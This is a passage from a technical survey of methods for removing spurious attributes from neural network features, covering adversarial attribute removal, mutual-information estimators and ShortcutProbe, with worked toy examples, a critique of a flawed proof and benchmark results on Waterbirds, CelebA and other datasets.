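$H(a)$ is the entropy of the attribute, or the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the features. The data fix this term, so training can only raise $H(a \mid \phi(x))$, the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Calculating that remainder requires the true probability of each background given the features, which nobody knows. Kim and colleagues use the adversary's own estimate, $Q(a \mid \phi(x))$, in its place, and arrive at

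$$\min_{\phi,\,h}\; \max_{c}\;\; L_y + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a} Q(a \mid \phi(x)) \log Q(a \mid \phi(x))\Big] - \mu\, L_a$$

The last term is the reversed loss described earlier. The middle term is the negative entropy of the adversary's output, which the feature extractor lowers by making the adversary's predictions less certain. The adversary stays fixed for this part of the update.

The entropy term is useful because the reversed loss alone favours confident mistakes over uncertainty. An adversary that gives probability 0.05 to the true background has a loss of 3.00, far above the 0.69 of a coin flip, but its features still reveal the background, since anyone could recover it by swapping the adversary's answers. The entropy of such an output is only 0.20, compared with 0.69 for an even split between water and land, so the entropy term favours the even split.

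The main experiment used coloured handwritten digits. In training, each digit had its own typical colour, and in testing the colours were random. The less the colours varied around the typical one, the better they predicted the digit. Kim and colleagues published these results as a plot. Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, later listed the figures next to their own ERM baseline and their own method:

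| Spread of the colours | ERM | Turning a Blind Eye | Learning Not to Learn | Ragonesi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 (strongest bias) | 47.6% | 67.6% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| 0.035 | 72.0% | 82.5% | 92.9% | 97.3% |
| 0.050 (weakest bias) | 87.0% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 98.2% |

Turning a Blind Eye, an earlier method, trains the features until the adversary's output is close to uniform. Kim and colleagues' network did about as well as one trained and tested on grey digits, where colour could not help.

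Kim and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats and tested it on dark dogs and bright cats, so every test image was bias-conflicting. Accuracy was 75.0% with ordinary training, 83.6% with gradient reversal alone and 90.3% with the full method. When the training and test sets were swapped, accuracy was 66.5%, 78.1% and 87.3%. The gain was smaller for faces. A network that learned gender from young women and older men scored 59.9% on older women and young men, and the full method raised this to 68.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that age and gender are harder to separate than colour and shape, so removing information about one also removes useful information about the other.

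### The argument and its premises

Kim and colleagues say that by the end of training the adversary fails because the features no longer contain the bias, and not because the adversary is badly trained. Their case for the method has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the features contain no information about an attribute, no prediction made from them can depend on it.
2. If the adversary cannot predict the attribute, the features contain no information about it.
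3. So once the adversary fails, the classifier is free of the bias.

The first premise, that anything computed from features independent of the background is also independent of it, is mathematically true. It is less clear whether anyone should want such features.

### Independence excludes the correct classifier

In the toy dataset, waterbirds make up 95% of the images with water and 5% of those with land. A classifier that labels every bird correctly therefore predicts "waterbird" for 95% of the water images and 5% of the land images, so its predictions are strongly correlated with the background. The bird classifier with 92% accuracy never uses the background, but its predictions are also strongly correlated with it, because it predicts "waterbird" for 87.8% of the water images and 12.2% of the land images.

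A classifier whose predictions are independent of the background must predict "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds. The true share of waterbirds differs by 90 percentage points between them, and closing each point of that gap requires errors on 1% of the images with one background or the other. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 90%. Because the backgrounds are equally common, the average error is at least 45%, and accuracy cannot exceed 55%.

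One classifier that reaches this limit answers "waterbird" for half of the images on each background:

| Group | Images | Right, correct classifier | Right, best independent classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 475 | 250 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 475 | 250 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All images | 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) | 550 (55%) |

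Even the 55% depends on using the background. The classifier in the table labels every waterbird on land correctly, but only about half of those on water. A classifier that used only the bird would treat waterbirds the same on both backgrounds. Its predictions could be independent of the background only if it predicted "waterbird" equally often for both kinds of bird, which gives 50%, the same as guessing.

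The same conflict appears in the mutual information between the features and the background. If the bird label can be read from the features without error, they contain at least as much information about the background as the label does, which is $0.69 - 0.20 = 0.49$ nats in the toy dataset. Kim and colleagues define biased training data as data in which the label and the attribute share a large amount of information, so a network that classifies such data correctly cannot reach their target of zero.

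How much harm this does depends on $\lambda$. Features that contain only the bird give $L_y = 0$ and $L_a = 0.20$, whereas features that contain nothing give 0.69 for both losses. The adversarial objective is then $-0.20\lambda$ for the bird features and $0.69 - 0.69\lambda$ for the empty ones. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.4, minimising the objective favours the empty features.

The dogs and cats are an extreme case, because every dog in the training set was bright and every cat was dark. On that set, a prediction independent of brightness could do no better than always naming the more common animal. Yet Kim and colleagues' network agreed with their reference labels on 96.4% of an ordinary test set, so its predictions cannot have been independent of brightness on images like those it was trained on. The method evidently helped without reaching its stated goal, possibly because the adversary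 had to predict colour in eight levels from a reduced copy of the image. Features that record the exact shade help with this more than features that record the animal's shape, so the penalty would affect the shade features more.

### Independence within each class

The conflict disappears if independence has to hold only among images with the same label:

$$\phi(x) \perp a \;\mid\; y$$

Under this condition, the features of waterbirds must not depend on the background. The correct classifier satisfies it because it predicts "waterbird" for every waterbird on either background. The bird classifier with 92% accuracy also satisfies it. The background classifier violates it as badly as possible, since it gets all waterbirds on water right and all those on land wrong. Researchers in algorithmic fairness call the class-conditional requirement equality of odds when it applies to predictions, and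 the unconditional one demographic parity.

To train for it, the adversary receives the true label along with the features:

$$\min_{\phi,\,h}\; \max_{c}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(\phi(x)), y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(c(\phi(x), y), a)\big]$$

The adversary already has the label, so features that contain only the bird add no information about the spurious attribute. Its loss is then 0.20, the highest that any features can produce against an optimally trained adversary. Empty features also give 0.20 but have a much higher loss on the bird label, so the bird features achieve a better overall objective for every value of $\lambda$.

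Balancing the data has a related effect. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used balanced data to measure how well tweeters' demographic attributes could be predicted from a classifier's features. In one of their datasets, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones, so a predictor of gender could do well simply by predicting sentiment. They therefore trained and tested the predictor on data in which sentiment and gender were unrelated.

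Class-conditional independence also has practical limits. The adversary can learn to distinguish backgrounds only from classes that contain both, and one of the two classes in Waterbirds has just 56 images on the rarer background. If the correlation is complete, as with the dogs and cats, the attribute never varies within a class, so the condition holds for any features and does not constrain them.

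### An adversary can fail while the attribute remains

The second premise has a weakness that follows from the mathematics of the loss. For any adversary,

$$L_a(\phi, c) = H(a \mid \phi(x)) + \text{(the error in the adversary's probabilities)},$$

where the error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. A high loss can mean that little information remains or that this particular adversary makes poor use of it. The reversed gradient raises the sum, and does not distinguish between the two parts.

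Elazar and Goldberg tested this on a small recurrent network trained on tweets, either to judge sentiment or to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user. They also trained the network to prevent an adversary from predicting the author's race, gender or age. Then they froze the network and trained a second predictor, which they called an attacker, from scratch on its features. In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race correctly 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. The attacker, with the same architecture and data, reached 56.0%.

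| Task | Attribute | Attacker after ordinary training | Attacker after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

These datasets were balanced, so chance was 50% and the task label didn't help predict the attribute. Adversarial training removed some information about the attribute in every case, but less than the adversary's failure to predict it suggested. With 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy on race rose to 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, higher values of $\lambda$ and several adversaries at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely.

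A 2019 follow-up by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues weakens part of this evidence. *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited* returned to the mention task and found that the attacker generalised poorly to new tweets, both from the same source and from others. Some of what it had recovered may therefore have been specific to the sample rather than a general sign of race, gender or age. This makes the remaining leak look smaller, but the second premise still fails, because the original adversary had missed patterns that a new predictor could find in the same data.

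Recovering an attribute from the features also does not prove that the classifier uses it. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining worked without changing the features, so the features can still encode the background if the last layer gives it little weight.

### Equal accuracy from clean and contaminated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, go further and prove that an adversary's accuracy can be the same whether or not the attribute has been removed. They deliberately use an easy setting. An encoder supplies two separate sets of features, one that perfectly predicts the task label and one that perfectly predicts the spurious attribute. A linear layer combines them, and two linear heads then predict the label and the attribute from the result. The layer can remove the attribute simply by dropping the second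 set.

The theorem says that there is another layer that keeps part of the second set, gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy and separates the classes by a wider margin. It applies when the attribute helps to predict the label on the hardest examples, those closest to the decision boundary. For example, take one image from each group and give it a bird score, positive for waterbirds, and a background score, positive for water:

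| Image | Bird score | Background score | Clean: bird score only | Contaminated: 0.8 × bird + 0.6 × background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Waterbird on land | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Landbird on water | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.8 |

Both versions classify all four birds correctly. An adversary that multiplies the result by a single weight can use only its sign, and the signs in the last two columns are identical, so the adversary is equally accurate on both versions. But the closest example is 1.4 from the boundary in the contaminated version and 1 in the clean one, so training that favours a wide margin will select the contaminated version. That version misclassifies a hard-to-recognise waterbird on land with a bird score of 0.5 and a background score of −1, giving it −0.2, while the clean version correctly gives it 0.5.

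Kumar and colleagues also prove that, under a further condition on the hardest examples, the contaminated layer scores better than the clean one on the full adversarial objective, which includes the adversary's loss. The theorem covers only a frozen encoder, linear layers and a margin-based loss. It shows that such a solution exists, but experiments are needed to determine whether real training finds one.

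To answer it, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, without those restrictions. The tasks included MultiNLI, with negation words as the spurious attribute, and two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race. They varied how often the label and the attribute agreed, and chose the adversary's strength that removed the attribute best. Their measure, the spuriousness score, compares a classifier's accuracy on bias-conflicting examples with that of a clean classifier, trained on data in which the attribute never varies:

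$$\psi(f) = \left| 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(\text{bias-conflicting})}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{bias-conflicting})} \right|$$

If the clean classifier gets 92% of these examples right and another gets 69%, the second has a score of 0.25.

On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score at every level of correlation but left it well above zero. On both sets of tweets, it made no significant difference compared with ERM. In a synthetic task, the label depended on whether a sentence contained a number word, and the attribute was sentence length. ERM had a score of zero on this task, and adversarial training raised it. Kumar and colleagues also started from a classifier that did not use the attribute, and adversarial training made it use the attribute. This is their most damaging result, because a method for removing bias should at least not add bias to an unbiased classifier.

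On MultiNLI, a probe's accuracy at predicting the attribute did not fall to 50% but levelled off at a value that rose with the correlation between attribute and label. Kumar and colleagues point out that this would happen even if removal had succeeded, because the features needed for the task would still predict the attribute that often. In the toy dataset that level is 95%, so an adversary with 95% accuracy may be using only the features that identify the bird, or features that still encode the spurious attribute. If its accuracy drops to 50%, the features that identify the bird may have been removed too.

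### Keeping the two sides in balance

Adversarial training also has to keep the adversary neither too weak nor too strong. The feature extractor can defeat a weak adversary without removing much information about the background. If the adversary is too strong, the extractor gets almost no gradient to learn from, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the score for the true background is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the adversary gives to that background. The size of this gradient is 0.4 at $p = 0.6$ but only 0.001 at $p = 0.999$.

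*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* states that ordinary gradient descent with the reversal layer converges to a saddle point, where neither side can improve on its own. But when Elazar and Goldberg set $\lambda$ above 5, training became so unstable that main-task accuracy never rose above 50%.

Ragonesi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by estimating the mutual information more directly. Their estimator is a network $T$ that receives features together with an attribute value. It learns to give high scores to true pairs and low scores to pairs in which the attribute value $\tilde a$ comes from another example:

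$$\hat I = \max_T \; \mathbb{E}\big[T(\phi(x), a)\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(\phi(x), \tilde a)}\big]$$

The feature extractor minimises this quantity, a lower bound on the mutual information, along with the ordinary loss. According to Ragonesi and colleagues, the estimator does not compete with the extractor, so it can train to convergence before each extractor update without the gradients vanishing. They updated the estimator 80 times for every update of the digit classifier. However, the extractor still minimises a quantity that the estimator maximises, so the method keeps the structure of the adversarial game and changes the loss and the schedule.

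It beat Learning Not to Learn on the digits at every strength of bias, although Kim and colleagues did not report how much their results varied between runs. The two methods were about equal on the faces. Ragonesi and colleagues used only 2,000 training faces because plain ERM did significantly better than the published results when trained on the full sets. The baseline in the earlier comparison may therefore have been weak.

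Training was still unstable, and became more so as $\lambda$ rose. The estimator worked best with large batches, few features and limits on the size of the gradient. Ragonesi and colleagues suggest choosing the largest $\lambda$ at which the network can still fit its training labels. This rule needs no unbiased validation data, and it avoids full independence, which would make those labels impossible to fit.

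Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, criticise both methods for comparing each example's features only with its own attribute label. The features of a red zero may become unrelated to the label "red" but still be related to the pink or ruby of other digits. Their method splits the features into a part for the target and a part for the bias. The estimator then compares the target part of one example with the bias parts of all examples that have a similar attribute, and the feature extractor learns to remove any relation the estimator finds.

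### Results on Waterbirds and on skin lesions

In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) tested an adversary on the usual benchmarks for group robustness. The adversary is a linear classifier trained to recognise the attribute in a separate set of examples, such as images with and without stripes. The penalty is the squared length of the classifier's weight vector, which would be zero if the features contained no information about the attribute. They apply it at several layers because penalising only the last features was not always enough. In one network trained on striped digits, accuracy on plain digits was 84% with the penalty on the last features only and about 98% when they also penalised the widest layer.

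Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.9%, compared with 79.7% for ERM and 86.9% for Group DRO. On Waterbirds it was 68.2%, below ERM's 85.5% and Group DRO's 87.1%. The ERM and Group DRO figures come from Idrissi and colleagues, so the conditions were not identical, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 17 points. The conflict between independence and accuracy cannot explain it either, because the adversary learned to predict the background on the Waterbirds validation set, where background is unrelated to the type of bird. Klochkov and colleagues suspect that simple visual features such as backgrounds are too deeply embedded in the network to remove in this way.

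Results on medical images are also mixed. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) applied Learning Not to Learn to melanoma detection. They skewed the training data so that surgical pen marks appeared only next to malignant lesions, then tested the classifier on 130 lesions photographed both with and without marks. On the marked photographs, the method raised AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, from 0.902 to 0.957. An ordinarily trained classifier scored 0.990 on the unmarked photographs.

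The same method did worse when the attribute was camera type, which the researchers inferred from image size. Across five networks and five test sets, it had a lower AUC than ordinary training in 15 of the 25 comparisons. With one network, AUC on a set of ordinary clinical photographs fell from 0.775 to 0.630.

Some recent work on known biases does not use a reversed gradient. For example, *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) has a fine-tuning stage that penalises the component of the ordinary loss gradient along estimated bias directions.

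## Maximising the target loss on spurious directions

An attribute adversary is meant to remove the spurious attribute from a network's features. ShortcutProbe (Zheng et al.) keeps the features fixed and changes how the last layer uses them, without bias annotations at any step. It first looks for a few directions in feature space that lead a trained network to give the same answer for images of different classes. It then retrains the last layer so that those directions predict the label badly.

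### Finding directions from shared mistakes

Zheng and colleagues start with a network trained by ERM and divide the validation set in two. They take the probe set from one half and use it both to find the directions and to retrain the last layer. They use the other half to choose hyperparameters. Training images would make a poor probe set because the network has memorised many of them and makes too few mistakes on them.

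Within each class, the researchers rank the held-out examples by loss and split the ranking in half. From each half they keep the fraction $r$ on which the network is most confident. The high-loss half approximates the network's mistakes and the low-loss half its correct predictions, but even a network that makes no mistakes has a high-loss half. On Waterbirds $r$ is 30%, so the probe set contains about 180 of the 1,199 validation images.

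The directions are the columns of a matrix $A$, which has one row for each of the network's $D$ features and one column for each of $K$ directions. The columns span a subspace, and the projection

$$P = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

sends a feature vector to the nearest point in it. For example, with two features and the single direction $A = (3, 4)^\top$, the features $(2, 1)$ become $(1.2, 1.6)$. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so two directions amount to 4,096 numbers to learn.

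Write $\hat y(x)$ for the label that the trained network predicts, whether or not it is correct. With the network fixed, training adjusts $A$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(P\phi(x)), \hat y(x))\big] + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert P\phi(x) - \phi(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

The first term is small when the last layer reproduces the network's own prediction from the projected features alone. The second term, with strength $\eta$, keeps the projection close to the original features.

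The first term does not single out spurious attributes, since a subspace that carried everything the last layer relies on, including the bird cue, would also reproduce the network's predictions. The make-up of the batches steers the search towards the background, because half the examples assigned to each class belong there and half do not. Suppose that the network scores "waterbird" as the bird cue plus twice the background cue, where each cue is +1 or −1. It then labels every image with a water background "waterbird". In a batch of such images, half waterbirds and half landbirds, the waterbirds score 3 and the landbirds 1, and the average loss in predicting "waterbird" is 0.18. If the subspace keeps only the background, every image scores 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. With 95% waterbirds in the batch, the loss would be 0.06 with the bird cue and 0.13 without it, so the search would keep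 the bird cue.

On its own, the second term instead selects the $K$ directions that account for most of the squared length of the features, whatever they represent. In Waterbirds these may well reflect the background, which fills much of each image, but a subtle attribute might not account for much of the squared length. Zheng and colleagues set $\eta$ to 5 on Waterbirds and 10 on CheXpert, so the second term could have a large influence on the result.

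To see what the method had found, they looked up the five training images closest to each direction. On Waterbirds, one direction matched images with land backgrounds and the other images with water. This is weak evidence, because 95% of landbirds in the training set appear on land, so a direction for bird type would also return five land backgrounds about three times in four. The CelebA result is more convincing. One direction matched men and the other women, and only 48% of the people without blond hair are men, so a direction for hair colour would rarely return five men.

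### The ratio and its gradient

For retraining, each batch contains equal numbers of examples that the original network classified correctly and incorrectly, within every class. Let $L_{\text{ori}}$ be the average loss of the last layer on the full features, and $L_{\text{spu}}$ the shortcut loss, its average loss on the projected features. Both use the true labels. The objective is

$$\min_h \; \lambda\, \frac{L_{\text{ori}}}{L_{\text{spu}}}$$

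By the quotient rule, its gradient is

$$\lambda\,\nabla \frac{L_{\text{ori}}}{L_{\text{spu}}} = \frac{\lambda}{L_{\text{spu}}}\left(\nabla L_{\text{ori}} - \frac{L_{\text{ori}}}{L_{\text{spu}}}\,\nabla L_{\text{spu}}\right)$$

A step against this gradient lowers the ordinary loss and raises the shortcut loss. The relative weight on raising $L_{\text{spu}}$ is the ratio itself, $L_{\text{ori}}/L_{\text{spu}}$. This weight is 0.5 when $L_{\text{ori}} = 0.3$ and $L_{\text{spu}} = 0.6$, but falls to 0.05 when they reach 0.05 and 1.0. It therefore shrinks as the classifier improves, whereas the weight $\mu$ in an objective such as $L_{\text{ori}} - \mu L_{\text{spu}}$ stays constant.

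The constant $\lambda$ does not appear in this relative weight. Zheng and colleagues call $\lambda$ the regularisation strength and report that regularisation weakens as it increases, but multiplying an objective by a positive constant cannot move its minimum. The algorithm in their appendix follows the printed formula, multiplying the gradient of the ratio by $\lambda$ and by the learning rate $\beta$. If the experiments did the same, $\lambda$ only rescaled the steps. The product $\lambda\beta$ was 0.005 on Waterbirds and 0.15 on CheXpert. The only other influence on the weights is a small L2 penalty, which at the published settings would shrink them by about 1% over the whole run.

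Step size can still affect the outcome. A linear classifier can almost always separate 180 images with 2,048 features, even without using the two spurious directions. Scaling up the weights of such a classifier indefinitely drives $L_{\text{ori}}$, and therefore the ratio, towards zero. The same is true of many classifiers that partly use the background to separate the images. Minimising the ratio does not determine which of these classifiers training finds, so the result also depends on the initial weights, the step size and when training stops.

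### The theoretical argument

Zheng and colleagues justify the ratio with a result about memorised noise. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2023) studies inputs with a core part that determines the label and a spurious part unrelated to it, such as a border of random noise around a digit. A model with more parameters than training examples can still memorise which noise came with which label. Bombari and Mondelli measure this by replacing the core part of a training example $x$ and keeping its noise, which gives a spurious-only example $\tilde x$. If the model's output on $\tilde x$ still varies with the label of $x$, the model has memorised the noise.

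For linear regression on fixed features, they show that

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x), y\big) \le \gamma \sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(y)}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\phi(\tilde x)^\top O\, \phi(x)}{\lVert O\phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the model's squared error on new examples, and $O$ is a projection that removes any component in the span of the other training examples' features. The bound relies on the alignment $\gamma$ being roughly the same for all examples, which Bombari and Mondelli prove for two types of model.

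Write $e = O\phi(x)$ and $\tilde e = O\phi(\tilde x)$ for the two residuals. Proposition 1 in the ShortcutProbe paper states that

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde e\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert}$$

Zheng and colleagues interpret the two lengths as prediction errors, one on spurious-only examples and the other on complete examples. They then approximate $\gamma$ by $L_{\text{spu}}/L_{\text{ori}}$, so minimising their objective would maximise $\gamma$.

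The proposition is false in general. The numerator of $\gamma$ is $\tilde e^\top e = \lVert\tilde e\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the residuals. The cosine can be dropped only if the residuals point in the same direction. For $\tilde e = (1, 0)$, the proposition gives an alignment of 1 both when $e = (0.6, 0.8)$, where the true value is 0.6, and when $e = (0, 1)$, where it is 0.

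The proof gets this condition backwards. It treats the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\tilde e^\top e \le \lVert\tilde e\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert$, as an equality because the residuals are not multiples of each other, but for non-zero vectors equality requires one to be a positive multiple of the other. The proof also uses the inverse of $O$, which does not exist because $O$ sends some non-zero vectors to zero, and it replaces the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages, which independence does not justify. Bombari and Mondelli leave $x$ itself out of the examples that define $O$, but the ShortcutProbe paper includes every training example, which makes $e$ zero and $\gamma$ undefined for any training image.

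The argument would still fail if the proof were corrected. The residuals depend on the features alone and contain neither labels nor the weights of the last layer, so their lengths are not prediction errors. Retraining the last layer on fixed features cannot change $\gamma$. Also, $\gamma$ appears in an upper bound on memorisation, and raising that bound allows more memorisation. Zheng and colleagues reply to this last point that the bound describes the model before it has learned the shortcut, when the spurious attribute still gives a high loss, and that retraining returns the model to that state. This may be a useful intuition, but the lemma does not prove it. The lemma also concerns attributes unrelated to the label, unlike the backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set.

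### Maximum loss and ignorance

Without the theory, the only support for the method is its objective and the experiments. The objective is based on the idea that a high shortcut loss is a sign that the classifier no longer uses the shortcut, and a small model shows when that is wrong. Suppose the projected features are a single number, $s = +1$ for water and $-1$ for land, which the last layer multiplies by a weight $w$. A positive $w$ favours "waterbird" on water, and a negative $w$ favours "landbird" on water. When $w = 0$, the model ignores the background and gives the two birds equal probabilities, which is also where the entropy of the prediction is highest.

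| Weight $w$ | Shortcut loss, balanced data | Shortcut loss, 95% bias-aligned data | Entropy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.127 | 2.027 | 0.365 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 1.127 | 0.227 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 2.018 | 0.218 | 0.090 |

On balanced data, ignoring the background gives the lowest shortcut loss, so maximising the loss moves $w$ away from zero in whichever direction it already points. On data where the background matches the label 95% of the time, the classifier with the highest loss in the table uses the background in reverse, confidently answering "landbird" whenever it detects water.

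If a share $q$ of the examples is bias-aligned, the slope of the shortcut loss is $\sigma(w) - q$, where $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ is the probability that the background alone gives to its usual label. Raising the loss therefore reduces a positive weight $w$ only while that probability is below $q$. With 95% aligned data, it reduces the weight up to $w = 2.94$ and beyond that makes the classifier rely more on the background. With balanced data, it increases any positive weight. ShortcutProbe's batches are likely to be close to balanced, because half of their examples are ones that the original network got wrong, and these are bias-conflicting if the background caused the mistakes.

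The ordinary loss limits the background weight. With an added bird cue that always matches the label and has a weight of 2, $L_{\text{ori}}$ on balanced data is 0.127 at $w = 0$ and 0.356 at $w = \pm 2$, because a large background weight weakens the correct answer on half the images. The ratio rises from 0.18 to 0.32, so minimising it favours ignoring the background. Subtracting the losses with equal weight would give −0.57 at $w = 0$ and −0.77 at $w = \pm 2$, which would favour using the background. The ratio avoids this here because it gives the ascent a small relative weight.

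That protection is incomplete when the bird cue is sometimes wrong. The toy dataset's bird cue is right for 92% of images, and on balanced backgrounds the ratio behaves as follows:

| Bird weight | Background weight | $L_{\text{ori}}$ | $L_{\text{spu}}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.44 | 0 | 0.279 | 0.693 | 0.402 |
| 3.5 | ±2 | 0.383 | 1.127 | 0.340 |
| 5.5 | ±4 | 0.541 | 2.018 | 0.268 |

The first classifier has the lowest ordinary loss and the highest ratio. As both weights grow, the ratio keeps falling towards 0.16, twice the error rate of the bird cue. All three classifiers follow the bird cue on these images, so each is right 92% of the time in every group, and their worst-group accuracy is the same. The difference would show on a bird that is harder to see. If its cue has half the usual strength, it contributes 2.75 to the third classifier's score, while a conflicting background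 contributes 4, so the classifier follows the background.

Retraining starts from the ERM classifier and takes a limited number of steps, so it may never get that far. But the shortcut term can hinder retraining from the start. On the toy dataset's training distribution, ERM learns a weight of 2.44 for the bird and 2.94 for the background. When retraining begins on balanced batches, the ordinary loss pulls the background weight down with a slope of 0.31, while the shortcut term pushes it up with a slope of 0.20. The weight therefore falls about a third as fast as it would in plain retraining on the same batches.

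### Maximising entropy instead

Attribute adversaries have the same problem, which is why Kim and colleagues added an entropy term to Learning Not to Learn. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, illustrate it with an attribute that has three possible values, the first of which is correct. An adversary that gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 has the same loss as one that gives each a third, because the loss depends only on the probability given to the correct value. But the uneven prediction carries more information, with an entropy of 1.01 compared with 1.10 for the even one.

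Roy and Boddeti therefore train the adversary $c$ in the usual way but change what the feature extractor minimises. Its penalty is the distance of the adversary's output from the uniform distribution $U$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(c(\phi(x)) \,\|\, U\big) = \ln m - H\big(c(\phi(x))\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of attribute values and $H$ is the entropy. The penalty is zero only when every value has the same probability. Kim and colleagues keep the reversed loss alongside their entropy term, whereas Roy and Boddeti drop it. Roy and Boddeti's version also needs no attribute labels to update the feature extractor, although it still needs them to train the adversary. It did better than the other methods they tested on most of their tasks, which involved census-type data, faces under different lighting and two standard image datasets.

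The same idea can be applied to ShortcutProbe's last layer, with the bird label in place of the attribute. The penalty would be $\ln 2 - H(h(P\phi(x)))$ for two classes, averaged over the probe set. In the small model this equals 0 at $w = 0$ and 0.33 at $w = \pm 2$, regardless of how the labels and backgrounds are distributed. Minimising it moves the weight towards zero from both sides, so it cannot produce reversed reliance. It would not make up for a badly chosen subspace, because if $P$ also keeps part of the bird cue, the penalty discourages the use of that part too, and the ordinary loss has to counteract this.

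### Results on five datasets

The published experiments support ShortcutProbe more strongly than its theory does. Zheng and colleagues compared it with three other methods that can work without group labels. JTT ("just train twice") trains a network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. AFR (automatic feature reweighting) retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the network predicts poorly. DFR normally balances its retraining data by group, but in this comparison it could use only class labels. All the methods used the same half of the validation data, and the table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs.

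| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.3 ± 3.1% | 45.6 ± 2.9% | 22.0 ± 1.6% | 67.0 ± 0.4% | 58.5 ± 1.3% |
| JTT | 86.7 ± 1.0% | 40.6 ± 1.2% | 60.4 ± 4.9% | 71.6 ± 0.8% | 68.3 ± 0.9% |
| DFR, class labels only | 90.3 ± 2.1% | 72.2 ± 2.0% | 72.7 ± 1.5% | 72.6 ± 1.7% | 76.6 ± 0.8% |
| AFR | 88.7 ± 4.2% | 77.8 ± 1.5% | 72.4 ± 2.0% | 66.6 ± 0.3% | 74.6 ± 5.1% |
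| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 ± 0.6% | 83.4 ± 0.9% | 75.0 ± 0.7% | 74.3 ± 0.7% | 79.9 ± 0.6% |

ShortcutProbe came first on every dataset. Its lead was clearest on CelebA, at 5.6 points over AFR, and on CivilComments, at 3.3 points over DFR. On Waterbirds it led by half a point, much less than DFR's variation between runs. When DFR used group labels in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, its scores were higher than ShortcutProbe's by about two points on Waterbirds and five on CelebA, although the settings differed.

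Average accuracy sometimes fell as performance on the worst group improved. It dropped from 90.8% to 79.0% on CheXpert and from 95.2% to 91.4% on CelebA, but rose slightly on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Training took 210 seconds on Waterbirds, compared with 162 for DFR and 1,440 for JTT, which trains the whole network.

Results with other networks are similar, with one odd exception. A vision transformer improved from 69.5% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 20.9% to 75.1% on CheXpert. The larger ResNet-152 reached only 34.7% on Waterbirds after ShortcutProbe, up from 17.4% with ERM, and DFR and AFR did no better. A poorly trained base network could explain this, because a new last layer can only use information already in the features. If those features did not distinguish the birds, all three methods would fail.

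Zheng and colleagues also tested ShortcutProbe on NICO, which shows animals in labelled contexts, such as a dog running or a cat in a tree. The test images use contexts absent from training. ShortcutProbe reached 90.5% average accuracy, compared with 75.9% for ERM and 86.2% for SIFER. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) introduced SIFER, which attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and trains it to predict the target. At intervals, SIFER alters the layers below to erase the features that the auxiliary network uses, on the assumption that whatever a small network can pick up early is likely to be a shortcut.

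On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because they fool image classifiers, ShortcutProbe scored 45.3%, SIFER 40.0% and ERM 24.9%, all after training on nine broad ImageNet categories. These gains are harder to interpret than those in the table because ShortcutProbe's networks were already pretrained on ImageNet, while the baselines include methods with other kinds of pretraining. For NICO, the paper reports variation between runs only for its own method, which suggests that the other figures come from earlier work.

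### Probe data, number of directions and random directions

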